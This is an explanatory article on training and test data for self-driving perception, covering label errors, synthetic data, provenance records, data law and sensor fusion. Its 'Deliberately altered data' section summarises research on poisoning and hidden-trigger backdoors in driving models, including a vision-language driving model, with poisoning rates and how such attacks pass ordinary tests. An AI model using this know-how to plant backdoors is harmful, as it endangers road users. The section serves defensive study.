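The datasets must first share the same labelling rules. KITTI, a German driving dataset still widely used by researchers, has separate classes for pedestrians and seated people, and marks some regions as "don't care" instead of labelling the objects in them. If another dataset labels everyone as a pedestrian, the merged training set will give the model contradictory examples of whether a seated person is a pedestrian. If merging also discards the "don't care" marks, the model will learn to treat the cars in those regions as background.

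### Synthetic driving data

Simulators can produce scenes that are rare or too dangerous to film, and they can generate the labels automatically. Zhu and colleagues made synthetic rural scenes with a video-game engine and trained 13 detectors on three mixtures of real and synthetic images. They tested each detector on 517 real images. Adding 2,100 synthetic images to 4,200 real ones generally helped, and the best detector reached an mAP50 of 0.758. Adding 4,200 synthetic images offset the benefit, which the researchers attribute to differences between rendered and real scenes.

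No single proportion of synthetic images works everywhere. They made up a third of the better mixture in that experiment, but Zhu and colleagues cite another study in which accuracy peaked when 80% of the images were synthetic.

Which synthetic scenes a team adds seems to matter more than how many. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), an AI agent built on a GPT-6 model constructs scenes that target the detector's current weaknesses. In the first round, adding 0.17 synthetic frames per real frame gave better detection on nuScenes than a method that replayed existing scenes and added nearly one per real frame. By the third round the lead had grown, with about half as many synthetic frames in total as the replay method. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that plan a route through traffic. After each round of training,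 software tests the model in simulation and adjusts the mixture of real and synthetic data based on the results. This approach achieved better driving with fewer synthetic samples, though the experiments covered only two models and a few rounds.

If a team uses its test set to find a model's weaknesses and then generates similar scenes for training, a higher score on that test set is weaker evidence that the model will perform well on unfamiliar roads. The team needs to test the model on another set of real data that it did not use to choose the scenes.

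### Wrong and missing labels

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four widely used datasets, collecting at least 11 answers on each object's class. The number of labelled objects rose by 5.1% in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348. Some of the extra KITTI objects were in the "don't care" regions, and others were small or partly hidden. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% confidence in the label, the number of missing KITTI labels falls from 22,710 to 961, which is 2.4% of the original number of labels. These 961 include objects that a car should have no trouble seeing.

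Missing labels cause errors in both training and testing. If a model correctly detects an unlabelled pedestrian during training, the training software counts this as a mistake and adjusts the model to make such detections less likely. In a test, the same correct detection counts as a false alarm.

Different labels can also change which model looks best. YOLOv8-L, a common detector trained on the original KITTI labels, scored 74.7 out of 100 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. (This score averages over stricter overlap limits than mAP50.) Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that searches for objects described in words, scored 29.2 against the original labels and 39.4 against the new ones. The new labels therefore reversed the order of these two detectors, although Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remained largely stable overall.

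Wrong class labels are less common than missing boxes, but they also make detection worse. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) randomly assigned the wrong class to 20% of the labelled objects in part of KITTI, then corrected many of the errors. The class labels were still about 4% less accurate than the originals, and the detection score was 42.6, compared with 47.2 for the original labels.

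Boxes can also be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar typically takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, during which a car at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres. The dataset gives every box in a scan the same time stamp, but the lidar may have hit the car earlier or later. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in datasets that included Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. Fast-moving objects had the largest errors. Collecting more data with the same method would not average out these errors, because the method causes them. The errors affected test scores by more than a leading method typically improves on its predecessor, so some apparent progress on these benchmarks may come from fitting the errors.

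Software can help find bad labels by looking for places where they disagree with a trained detector. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic methods overlooked up to 66% of the errors. The same researchers later found that simply ranking disagreements by the detector's confidence beat three specialised methods. At its best setting, this ranking found 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes, but it cannot flag an unlabelled pedestrian whom the detector also misses.

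### What a random check can establish

People therefore still have to check labels, and checking all of them takes a lot of time. In the KITTI pedestrian study, deciding whether one box contained a pedestrian took about 125 seconds of work, spread over many short answers. At that rate, checking a million boxes would take nearly 35,000 hours.

Suppose a team instead draws 299 labels at random, checks them and finds no errors. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, the probability of such a clean sample would be:

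0.99^299 = 0.0495

If a team checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, the chance of finding no errors would be just under 5% at most. The number of labels needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset. To support a limit of 0.1%, the team would need to check about 3,000 labels without finding an error.

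The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, a clean sample of 299 supports a limit of 1.25%. The team also has to set the sample size in advance. If it plans to accept one error, it needs 473 labels from the start. It cannot check 299, find an error and then keep adding labels until the result looks good enough.

An overall error rate below 1% does not show that the labels for rare classes are accurate. Suppose one label in 1,000 is for a flashing yellow light. The sample of 299 then has a 74% chance of containing none of these labels. Even if every flashing yellow label in the dataset were wrong, this would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. To make the same claim about flashing yellow lights, the team has to check 299 of those labels. Doing this for each of the 43 classes in the road-sign example would take 12,857 checks.

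Checking every label in one category can still miss important errors. If labellers marked flashing yellow lights as steady, the mistakes are among the steady-yellow labels, so a check of everything labelled "flashing" will not find them. A sample of labels also cannot include objects that were never labelled. To estimate how many objects were missed, reviewers need to search whole images chosen at random from many different drives.

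### Duplicate labels

If a car waits behind a lorry for a minute and records ten frames a second, the lorry appears in 600 almost identical images. Unless the team removes most of them, training gives that lorry far more weight than one that passes in two seconds. Cameras with overlapping views also create duplicates, because they can record the same object at the same moment.

In the experiment described earlier, Zhou and colleagues removed labels of this second kind. For each object in an overlap, they calculated how much of its box lay within each camera's image. If the difference between the two views exceeded a threshold, they removed the label from the less complete view. They then trained YOLOv8 on the remaining labels, using different thresholds. The table gives mAP50 for the three nuScenes overlaps they highlight and for three of the six thresholds they tried on Argoverse 2.

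| Training data | All labels | Fewer duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, front and front-right cameras | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes, front and front-left cameras | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| nuScenes, front-right and back-right cameras | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Argoverse 2, 4.1% of labels removed | 0.640 | 0.630 |
| Argoverse 2, 5.0% of labels removed | 0.640 | 0.622 |
| Argoverse 2, 8.6% of labels removed | 0.640 | 0.604 |

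The 404 nuScenes frames come from only 10 scenes. Frames from the same scene show many of the same cars and buildings, so they provide much less evidence than 404 unrelated frames would. A gain of 0.02 could be due to chance. Repeating the training with different random starting values, and on other scenes, would help show whether it was. The paper is also inconsistent about the fourth overlap, between the front-left and back-left cameras. Its results section describes this as the best pair, with mAP50 rising from a general baseline of 0.72 to 0.77, but its conclusion lists it among the pairs that only matched their baselines.

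As Zhou and colleagues emphasise, scores on the much larger Argoverse 2 stayed fairly close to the baseline. But they were lower at all six thresholds, and fell further as more labels were deleted. Every object kept at least one label, so the drop did not come from removing objects entirely. It may have occurred because deleting a label while keeping the image leaves a visible object unlabelled, a fault that Penquitt and colleagues often found in KITTI.

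The results also don't show that a car needs fewer cameras, because Zhou and colleagues still tested the models on images from all of them. A label that adds little to training may describe a view that the car needs when another camera fails. If dirt covers the front camera, a cyclist in the overlap may be visible only at the edge of the side camera's image. The method removes labels from partial views like this, so a model trained without them could be worse at detecting the cyclist.

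The same caution applies to the paper's lidar experiment. Zhou and colleagues found that cameras and lidar overlap most for objects close to the car, and that removing nearby lidar data hardly affected detection. Yet in the comparison by Cao and colleagues, 13.5% of the labelled objects within 10 metres were found by the lidar detector but missed by the camera detector.

### Accidental correlations and tests that are too easy

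A model can learn to rely on anything that tends to accompany the right answer in its training data. For example, if every snowy image comes from one city, the model may associate snow with that city's road markings. Its scores will look good until it is used in snow elsewhere.

If the test data contains the same correlation as the training data, testing will not expose a model's reliance on it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on models that draw road maps from sensor data. The standard training and test sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often cover the same places, so a model can score well by memorizing those places. When researchers separated the sets by location, performance dropped significantly.

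Duplicates cause a similar problem if they appear in both the training and test data. The images that Zhu and colleagues collected are only 18 metres apart on average, so the same parked lorry can appear in both sets if neighbouring images are split between them. Splitting the data by whole drives, or preferably by area, avoids this. Software can also search for near-identical images across the two sets, although it may miss the same junction filmed from another direction.

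ISO/PAS 8800 treats independence between training and test data as a safety property of datasets, and Hawkins goes further by having people outside the development team create the final test set. But those people can still use the same tools as the developers. Hawkins's training data includes fog generated by simple mathematical models, and the finished model is tested on images with artificial haze. It meets the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the same formula produced both the fog and the haze, this result would mainly show that the model can handle fog generated by that formula. Testing on some real foggy images from a place not in the training data would make the evidence much stronger.

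### Maintaining the dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the dataset lifecycle to allow for new safety requirements and for weaknesses that appear once cars are on the road. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the usual process, which engineers call a *data flywheel*. The developer's systems flag probable mistakes in data from the fleet, labellers correct them, and the team retrains and releases the model. This process can miss pedestrians that neither the model nor the flagging software detects, so the team should also label some randomly chosen frames.

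Adding data to a dataset can invalidate earlier checks. For example, if 5,000 new night images all come from one motorway, they improve coverage of darkness but also create a new correlation between darkness and motorways. The team therefore has to repeat its coverage, label and independence checks on the new version, record what changed, and protect the data from tampering. Even if nobody edits the dataset, data drift can make it less representative after the model's release.

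## Tracing where data came from

To trace faulty labels to the cars they affect, a team needs a provenance record that tracks each image from the camera that captured it to the cars running models trained on it.

The industry has no universally accepted standard for showing that training data is trustworthy, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Reliable Training Data Paramount To AI Model Success*, a set of interviews mostly with companies that sell chips and design software. Each developer must therefore decide what to record. These entries for one invented image of the wet junction would be enough to trace most faults.

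| Entry | Example | What the team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Car 212, telephoto camera, 14 March 2026, 17:42 | Find everything from one car, place or day |
| Sensor and calibration version | Camera model B, calibration 31 | Remove images taken after a knock moved the camera |
| Consent or licence | Owner's contract, version 4 | Stop using the image when the permission ends |
| Transformations | Faces blurred, then cropped, with the software version for each step | Find every image that a faulty step changed |
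| Labeller | Supplier A, batch 17, labeller 88, instructions version 6 | Find other labels by the same person or under the same instructions |
| Dataset versions | Training set 6 | Find every dataset that contains the image |
| Models | Traffic-light model 6.0 | Find the cars that need a fix |

A team can easily neglect the last two rows, because an image can go into new datasets and models years after the car recorded it. If the record also links the dataset to safety requirements and test evidence, as Abbaspour and colleagues propose, the team can see which parts of the safety case depended on a faulty batch.

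### Hashes, signatures and versions

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so a team can detect a change by calculating the hash again. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for 10 million images would fill 320 megabytes. The team can then hash the complete list of hashes to get one code that identifies that version of the dataset.

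Someone who can alter both an image and its stored hash could still hide a change. A *digital signature* makes this harder. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the image has changed since.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises developers to sign the original data, have each person who revises it sign the revision, and log the changes in a ledger that allows new entries but no edits to old ones. Every lasting change to an image, even cropping or flipping it, should become a new entry. This version control lets a team rebuild the exact dataset used to train an old model. The agencies accept that developers sometimes need to delete old material. A team that deletes an image can keep its hash and record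 when and why it deleted the image.

A signature shows that data hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the data was correct. If a labeller marks a red light as green and the supplier signs the file, every later check of the signature will succeed. The NSA guidance similarly warns that signed records attached to photographs and other media help establish where an item came from, but not whether it is true.

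### A faulty batch

Suppose a developer has 10 million labelled frames, and 4% of them came from one supplier in a single batch:

0.04 × 10,000,000 = 400,000 frames

A check then shows that the supplier's staff labeled flashing yellow lights as steady. Searching the record for the batch number returns the 400,000 frames, along with any cropped or brightened copies. It also shows that 10,000 of the frames are in a test set, where a model's answer would be counted as correct if it mistook a flashing yellow light for a steady one.

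The next search is for models. In this example the developer has 50,000 cars, each with one traffic-light model and one pedestrian detector.

| Model | Link to the faulty batch | Cars that run it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light model 5.2 | None, because its training data is older than the batch | 12,000 |
| Traffic-light model 6.0 | Trained on the faulty labels | 30,000 |
| Traffic-light model 7.0 | Trained on newer images that a faulty model had labelled | 8,000 |
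| Pedestrian detector 3.1 | Same images, but with pedestrian labels from another supplier | 50,000 |

The fault affects 38,000 cars. A search for only the models trained directly on the batch would miss the 8,000 cars with model 7.0. Developers often use one model to label training data for the next, as Abbaspour and colleagues describe, so an error can outlast the batch that introduced it. If the record listed images but not who made each label, all 50,000 cars would look affected because of the pedestrian detector.

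The developer now has to stop using the batch, correct the test set and retest both affected models on flashing lights. If either model fails, the developer may need to keep the cars that use it away from junctions with flashing signals until it has retrained the model and updated the cars. Deleting the frames would not be enough, because the models have already been trained on them. In the United States, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and identify the vehicles involved.

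Without a record, all 10 million frames are suspect. At a minute per frame, relabelling them would take about 167,000 hours instead of 6,700. The developer could ask the supplier for a copy of the batch and match it by hash, but this would miss images since cropped or resized. Testing every model on a fresh set of correctly labelled flashing lights would be quicker and could clear some models of this fault. Any model that failed would need retraining on data of known origin. If the developer could not work out which cars were safe, it would have to restrict or recall all 50,000.

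### Deliberately altered data

The labelling supplier in this example made an honest mistake, but in *data poisoning* somebody deliberately adds, deletes or alters training data so that the model learns something wrong. Some attackers plant a *hidden trigger*, also called a backdoor. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, explains that the poisoned model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then misclassifies what the camera records.

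In 2021, Dede, Hamon and colleagues warned carmakers about data poisoning in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They called for continuous checks for malicious changes to the data, and for security policies that also covered outside suppliers. At the time, the evidence on attacks against AI in cars came only from theory and controlled experiments.

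More recent experiments show how hard a hidden trigger can be to remove. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues altered 10% of the training images for four lane-detection models. On ordinary images from a large public dataset, one poisoned model was 74.2% accurate, compared with 75.0% for a clean version. When the trigger was present, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on average. In photographs from closed roads, with a real object as the trigger, it succeeded 57% of the time.

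They then tried several defences on that model. Retraining it on clean data reduced the success rate of one type of attack only from 74% to 64%. Removing 400 of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer cut that rate to 16%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 21%. A general-purpose AI model that screened 100 altered images flagged 3% or 6% of them, depending on the trigger.

An attacker may need less than 10% of the data. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned a model that predicts the next few frames of video, which a second model uses to plan the car's path. The trigger was an oncoming rider with a particular appearance. After they altered 2.5% of the training clips, in 70% of cases the system both left the rider out of its prediction and planned to drive on. With 5% altered, this happened in 86% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. The supplier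 in the earlier example provided 4% of the frames, which is between the 2.5% and 5% altered here.

The poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the attack. Testing with many kinds of cyclist might have raised suspicion, because a different rider also set off the failure in 25% of cases and a bicycle in 31%. Shuai and colleagues tested no defences, and they measured planned paths without having the system drive. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered between 2.5% and 10% of the training data for models that answer questions about driving scenes. The trigger then worked in 75% to 100% of cases, while most of the ordinary scores improved, so this poisoning could also go unnoticed in ordinary tests.

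Screening works much better when the defender knows what to look for. In *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a detector identified over 99% of altered images after training on images with the same kind of alteration. In *SAGE* (2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues studied the more realistic case where investigators have confirmed only a few altered examples. In tests on small images of everyday objects and animals, their method found at least 480 of 500 altered images in attacks without triggers, while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

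Finding those first examples may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional annotators missed over 86% of subtly altered images. A provenance record can't identify them, since a malicious supplier can sign its own altered data. But once investigators have confirmed one example, they can use the record to find what else came from the same supplier. Limiting each supplier's share of the data is a weak defence. Han and colleagues also cite a study in which controlling 0.01% of a dataset collected from the web, equivalent to 1,000 frames in a set of 10 million, could have been enough for an attack.

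### When a source is withdrawn

A developer can also lose a source because a contract ends, a supplier closes or a law restricts its use. If the source is a map feed, the cars that use it need a replacement before the switch-off date. If the source is development data, cars on the road keep running their existing models, but the team may no longer be able to retrain those models or repeat an old test.

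Each row of the dependency inventory needs a contract end date, a notice period and a note of what the developer may keep after the contract ends. If it takes nine months to find, test and approve a new map supplier, but the current one can leave with three months' notice, the cars could go six months without map updates. When a labelling firm closes, its records of who labelled what may disappear, so the developer should collect them with every delivery.

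A licence can also rule out a particular use. nuScenes is free for non-commercial research, but a company needs a separate licence to train a product on it. If a team used nuScenes for a product by mistake, it would need the provenance record to find out which models to retrain.

### Laws that govern data

The EU Data Act and China's export rules govern data, while the US connected-vehicle rule governs components.

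Most of the EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives the user of a connected product, such as a car's owner or lessee, the right to obtain the data the product generates and to have the manufacturer share it with another company. Since 12 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new products so that users can access the data easily. The Act covers raw and pre-processed data, but not what software infers from it.

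The EU Data Act's most important provision for training is that a manufacturer may use non-personal data from a car only under a contract with the user. When the car changes hands, the manufacturer needs an agreement with the new user, so the provenance record should link each recording to the contract in force when it was made. EU privacy law also applies to personal data, such as recognisable faces. The Act can give developers new sources of data too, because a driver can ask the manufacturer to send data to an independent company, though that company may not use it to develop a competing car.

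Since October 2021, China's provisions on automotive data security have required companies to store "important data" in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it. Important data includes video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. In June 2025, regulators published draft guidelines on which data from vehicle development, automated driving and software updates counts as important. A team needs to check the current classification before each export.

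In January 2025 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that China did not allow the company to send training video abroad, and that the US government would not let it train its models in China. Tesla turned to public internet videos of Chinese streets and to simulation. Public videos can show local signs and road layouts, but they rarely come with a record of the camera or its calibration.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act also covers data governance, but it does not apply directly to the driving systems of most cars. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine where their data came from and how they prepared it. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

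However, Article 2(2) of the AI Act excludes AI safety components in type-approved vehicles from almost all of the Act, including Article 10. *Type approval* is the official confirmation that a vehicle model meets the rules, which a manufacturer needs before it can sell the model in the EU. Other articles instead require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under the vehicle laws. Until those rules exist, a carmaker has no direct duty under Article 10 for the data behind its traffic-light model.

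### The US rule on components

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule restricts components with links to China or Russia. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule covers hardware and software that connect the car to the outside world, such as cellular, satellite and Wi-Fi modules, as well as software that drives the car without a human. The software restrictions start with model year 2027, and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) and exempts those already on the road.

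These restrictions don't seem to cover a Chinese lidar that only senses the car's surroundings, because it isn't connectivity hardware, or a set of images labelled in China, because it isn't software. They would cover a driving model from a Chinese company. A car could lose several data sources at once if its connectivity module were banned, because map updates, weather alerts and remote assistance may all reach the car through it.

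The rule also makes some provenance records a legal requirement. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), manufacturers whose software supply chain has a foreign link must file a declaration at least 60 days before they first import or sell each model year. They must certify that the software has no prohibited link to China or Russia, and keep the evidence. The rule exempts software parts that a supplier completed before 17 March 2026, as long as no Chinese- or Russian-controlled company alters or maintains them afterwards. A carmaker can therefore keep using an older Chinese module, but the module's original supplier can no longer fix faults in it.

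Where a company installs software matters as well as who wrote it. Ford develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it in China, so the car needs government authorisation, according to *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), which cites Reuters. In June 2026 Ford was seeking approval for 2027 models that it expected to start importing in January. BIS aims to decide within 90 days, DLA Piper notes, and a manufacturer may not sell the affected cars while it waits.

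Congress may soon go further. In early December 2026, House and Senate sponsors agreed on a bill to ban Chinese vehicles (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). The ban would last at least 15 years (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The latest House text also restricts software and connectivity hardware linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (EconoTimes, *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible*, 2026). As of 5 December, the bill was not law, and the House planned to vote on it the following week.

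## Combining sensors when one of them is wrong or missing

Even a model trained on carefully checked data will make mistakes if the car feeds it bad measurements. Sensor fusion can limit the errors caused by one bad sensor or spread them to everything the car detects, depending on where the software combines the data and how much weight it gives each sensor.

### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

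A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. It does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it, for example from an object's apparent size. If the software assumes that pedestrians are 1.7 metres tall, it will estimate that a 1.3-metre-tall child standing 50 metres away is about 65 metres away. Trained models use many more clues, but their distance estimates still become less certain for objects further from the car.

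Radar measures distance from the delay of an echo, and relative speed from the change in its frequency. It is much worse at measuring direction. If a radar can separate only objects at least 4 degrees apart, two cars in neighbouring lanes 100 metres ahead may appear as one, because 4 degrees spans 7 metres at that distance.

Lidar measures distance and direction precisely, but its points spread out with distance. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a pedestrian there may be only one or two points wide. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which camera images helped recover small objects from sparse lidar data. They also cite a case in which lidar and radar revealed vehicles that cameras had missed behind larger objects.

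| Sensor | What it measures directly | What degrades it | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour and brightness | Darkness, glare, fog, dust, drops on the lens | Misses an object or misjudges its distance |
| Radar | Distance and relative speed | Reflections from bridges and guard rails, other radars | Reports an object that is not there, or merges two |
| Lidar | Distance and shape | Fog, snow, spray, a dirty window | Loses distant objects, or reports spray as something solid |

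### Early, intermediate and late fusion

*Early fusion* combines the data before the software looks for objects. For instance, the software can use the calibration to work out where each lidar point falls in the camera image, copy that pixel's colour onto the point, and run one detector on the coloured points. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called PointPainting, which attaches a model's guess about what the pixel shows, such as "car" or "road". If glare whitens the image, the lidar points keep their correct positions but carry wrong colours or guesses into the car's only detector.

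In *intermediate fusion*, each sensor has its own neural network, called an encoder, which turns the sensor's data into *features*, numbers that summarise what it detected. BEVFusion, a widely used research model, places camera and lidar features on a shared overhead map of the surroundings, and another network combines them and finds the objects. Thai and colleagues point out that an encoder can turn a corrupted image into features of the expected shape, so the next network processes them as usual.

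In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own complete detector, which produces a list of objects. The software then matches and merges the lists. A bad sensor can omit an object, add a false one or put a real one in the wrong place. Engineers can compare the lists directly, which makes faults easier to find than in a grid of features.

Late fusion discards weak evidence. If each detector lists only objects with a confidence score of at least 50%, a pedestrian that the camera and lidar detectors each score at 40% appears on neither list. An intermediate method could have combined the two weak signals. Late fusion also depends on correctly matching detections across sensors. If the radar and camera place the same car far enough apart, the software may register two cars.

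### An object 50 metres away

Suppose an object is 50 metres ahead. The camera's estimate is 52 metres, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 4 metres. The radar's is 50.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The software can merge them with the weighting from the earlier radar example, using the inverse of each sensor's variance (its standard deviation squared):

(52 ÷ 4² + 50.5 ÷ 1²) ÷ (1 ÷ 4² + 1 ÷ 1²) = 50.6 metres

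The radar gets 16 times the camera's weight. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the merged estimate has a standard deviation of 0.97 metres, slightly lower than the radar's.

Suppose a fault makes the radar read 80 metres while it still reports a standard deviation of 1 metre. The same formula gives 78.4 metres, which is 28 metres out, compared with 2 metres for the camera alone. The fused estimate would still have a calculated standard deviation of 0.97 metres, because that figure depends only on the uncertainties the sensors report. If the radar had reported a standard deviation of 30 metres instead, the result would have been 52.5 metres, and the fault would have added only about half a metre to the camera's error.

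A *consistency test* compares the readings before merging them. It divides the difference between them by their combined standard deviation:

(80 − 52) ÷ √(4² + 1²) = 28 ÷ 4.12 = 6.8

With normally distributed errors, two healthy readings would differ by more than 3 combined standard deviations only about once in 370 comparisons, and by 6.8 almost never, so the software can leave readings that far apart unmerged. With only two readings, the test cannot identify the faulty one, but earlier estimates can help. If the object was about 51 metres away a tenth of a second ago, it cannot be 80 metres away now, so the software should keep the camera's reading. It may also have to check whether the radar has detected a second vehicle further ahead.

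A smaller error can be harder to detect. If the radar has drifted to 56 metres, its reading differs from the camera's by only 0.97 combined standard deviations, which is normal. The fused estimate is then 55.8 metres, nearly three times as far from the truth as the camera's reading. Comparing the radar with earlier estimates may not reveal the drift. If it built up over a minute at ten readings a second, each reading moved only about a centimetre from the one before, and the earlier estimates drifted too.

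With a limit of 3 combined standard deviations, the radar could read as much as 64.4 metres and still pass, which would give a fused estimate of 63.6 metres. The test is this loose because the camera is imprecise. A lidar reading of 50.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres would differ from the drifted radar reading by 5.8 combined standard deviations and expose the fault. A tighter limit would also catch smaller faults, but it would reject more good readings.

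In intermediate fusion, the network learns during training how much weight to give each sensor, mostly from data in which both worked, so an engineer has no such formula to inspect. Some newer models estimate each sensor's uncertainty as they run and adjust the weights accordingly. They have the same problem as the formula, because a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it was not trained on.

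### Errors in timing and calibration

Two healthy sensors can also disagree because their data comes from different moments. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in 50 milliseconds, so if it uses a lidar scan that is 50 milliseconds old, a stopped lorry ahead appears 1.5 metres further away than it is. The error depends on relative speed, so it disappears for a lorry moving at the same speed and in the same direction as the car, and doubles for one approaching at 30 metres a second. If the delay is known, the software can correct the error by calculating how far the object has moved relative to the car since the scan. An unknown delay is much harder to correct for, and a 1.5-metre error would easily pass the camera and radar test above.

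A misaligned sensor, such as the knocked lidar described earlier, places objects too far to one side. At 60 metres, an error of half a degree shifts an object by 0.5 metres, roughly the width of a pedestrian. Early fusion could then give a pedestrian's lidar points the colour of the wall behind. In late fusion, the two detectors might each find the pedestrian, but at positions far enough apart for the software to count two people.

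### Tests with corrupted sensors

Researchers usually measure these effects by adding simulated faults to a public dataset and running trained detectors on it. Early examples include nuScenes-C and KITTI-C (2023), which simulate weather, sensor noise, motion and misalignment, and MultiCorrupt (2024), which has ten kinds of fault for testing detectors that fuse cameras and lidar. Researchers still use all three to test new models.

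In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested six camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes with 16 kinds of fault, each at three levels of severity. They scored the detectors with the *nuScenes detection score* (NDS), which combines mAP with how accurately a model estimates each object's position, size, direction and speed. Is-Fusion had the best score on clean data, 74.0 out of 100, and kept 62% of it on average when the data was faulty. CMT scored 72.9 and kept 67%, while BEVFusion scored 71.4 and kept 55%. A developer who chose a model by its clean score would therefore not get the most robust one.

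The effects of single faults also poorly predicted the effects of combined faults. Losing some of the camera views or a large share of the lidar's echoes had little effect, but the two losses together substantially reduced performance. Fog barely affected the scores at simulated visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but sharply reduced them at 50 metres. A team that tested each sensor separately, and only in moderate fog, could miss both problems.

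Liu and colleagues also tested four models that draw lane boundaries and crossings from live camera and lidar data. On clean data, their mAP ranged from 62.5 to 74.3 out of 100. In snow, it fell to between 19 and 24.

Thai and colleagues compared detectors on KITTI-C. The scores are for car detection, out of 100, and are averaged over five levels of corruption severity. The last column shows Focals Conv-F after the researchers added small networks that correct its camera and lidar features before or during fusion.

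| Condition | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | Focals Conv-F with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 78.6 | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 73.8 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Fog | 63.0 | 45.1 | 60.3 |
| Rain | 43.9 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| Snow | 27.3 | 34.6 | 54.7 |

Without repair, Focals Conv-F was 7 points better than MVX-Net on clean data and 18 points worse in fog. Its average over all 20 kinds of fault was 73.7, but it was that high only because many of the faults, such as a less dense lidar scan, hardly affected it. An operator in a snowy city would need to look at the snow score instead of the average.

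The repair left the original detector unchanged and did not lower its score on clean data, but the snow score was still more than 30 points below the clean one. The added networks learned from simulated faults, so they may help less in real snow. They also need some usable data from the sensor, since they correct poor features and cannot replace missing ones. RoboFusion, which takes its image features from a large general-purpose vision model, fell much less, from 88.0 on clean data to 85.3 in snow. Thai and colleagues took those figures from published results and did not rerun RoboFusion, so that comparison is less tightly controlled.

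*MambaFusion* (2026) reports an average mAP of 68.5 out of 100 across 20 kinds of fault in nuScenes-C, 7.2 points more than BEVFusion and 4.6 more than RoboFusion. The model lost 8.55% of its clean-data score, almost the same as RoboFusion's 8.58%, so its lead over RoboFusion comes from being more accurate on clean data. Its gains were modest when physical degradation affected both sensors at once.

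### When fusion does worse than a single sensor

Removing a sensor shows how much a fused model depends on it. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested three models on nuScenes with lidar and cameras together, with lidar alone and with cameras alone. These are the models' mAP scores out of 1.

| Model | Cameras and lidar | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
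| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost nothing. The car's six cameras still supplied useful data, since UniBEV scored 0.35 with cameras alone, but BEVFusion had never learned to use that data without lidar. A safety case for this model would be wrong to count the cameras as a backup for lidar.

A damaged sensor can be worse than no sensor. UniBEV had an NDS of 0.424 out of 1 with cameras alone. It scored slightly lower, 0.398, when it used both cameras and a lidar that had lost many of its beams, in the most severe version of that test.

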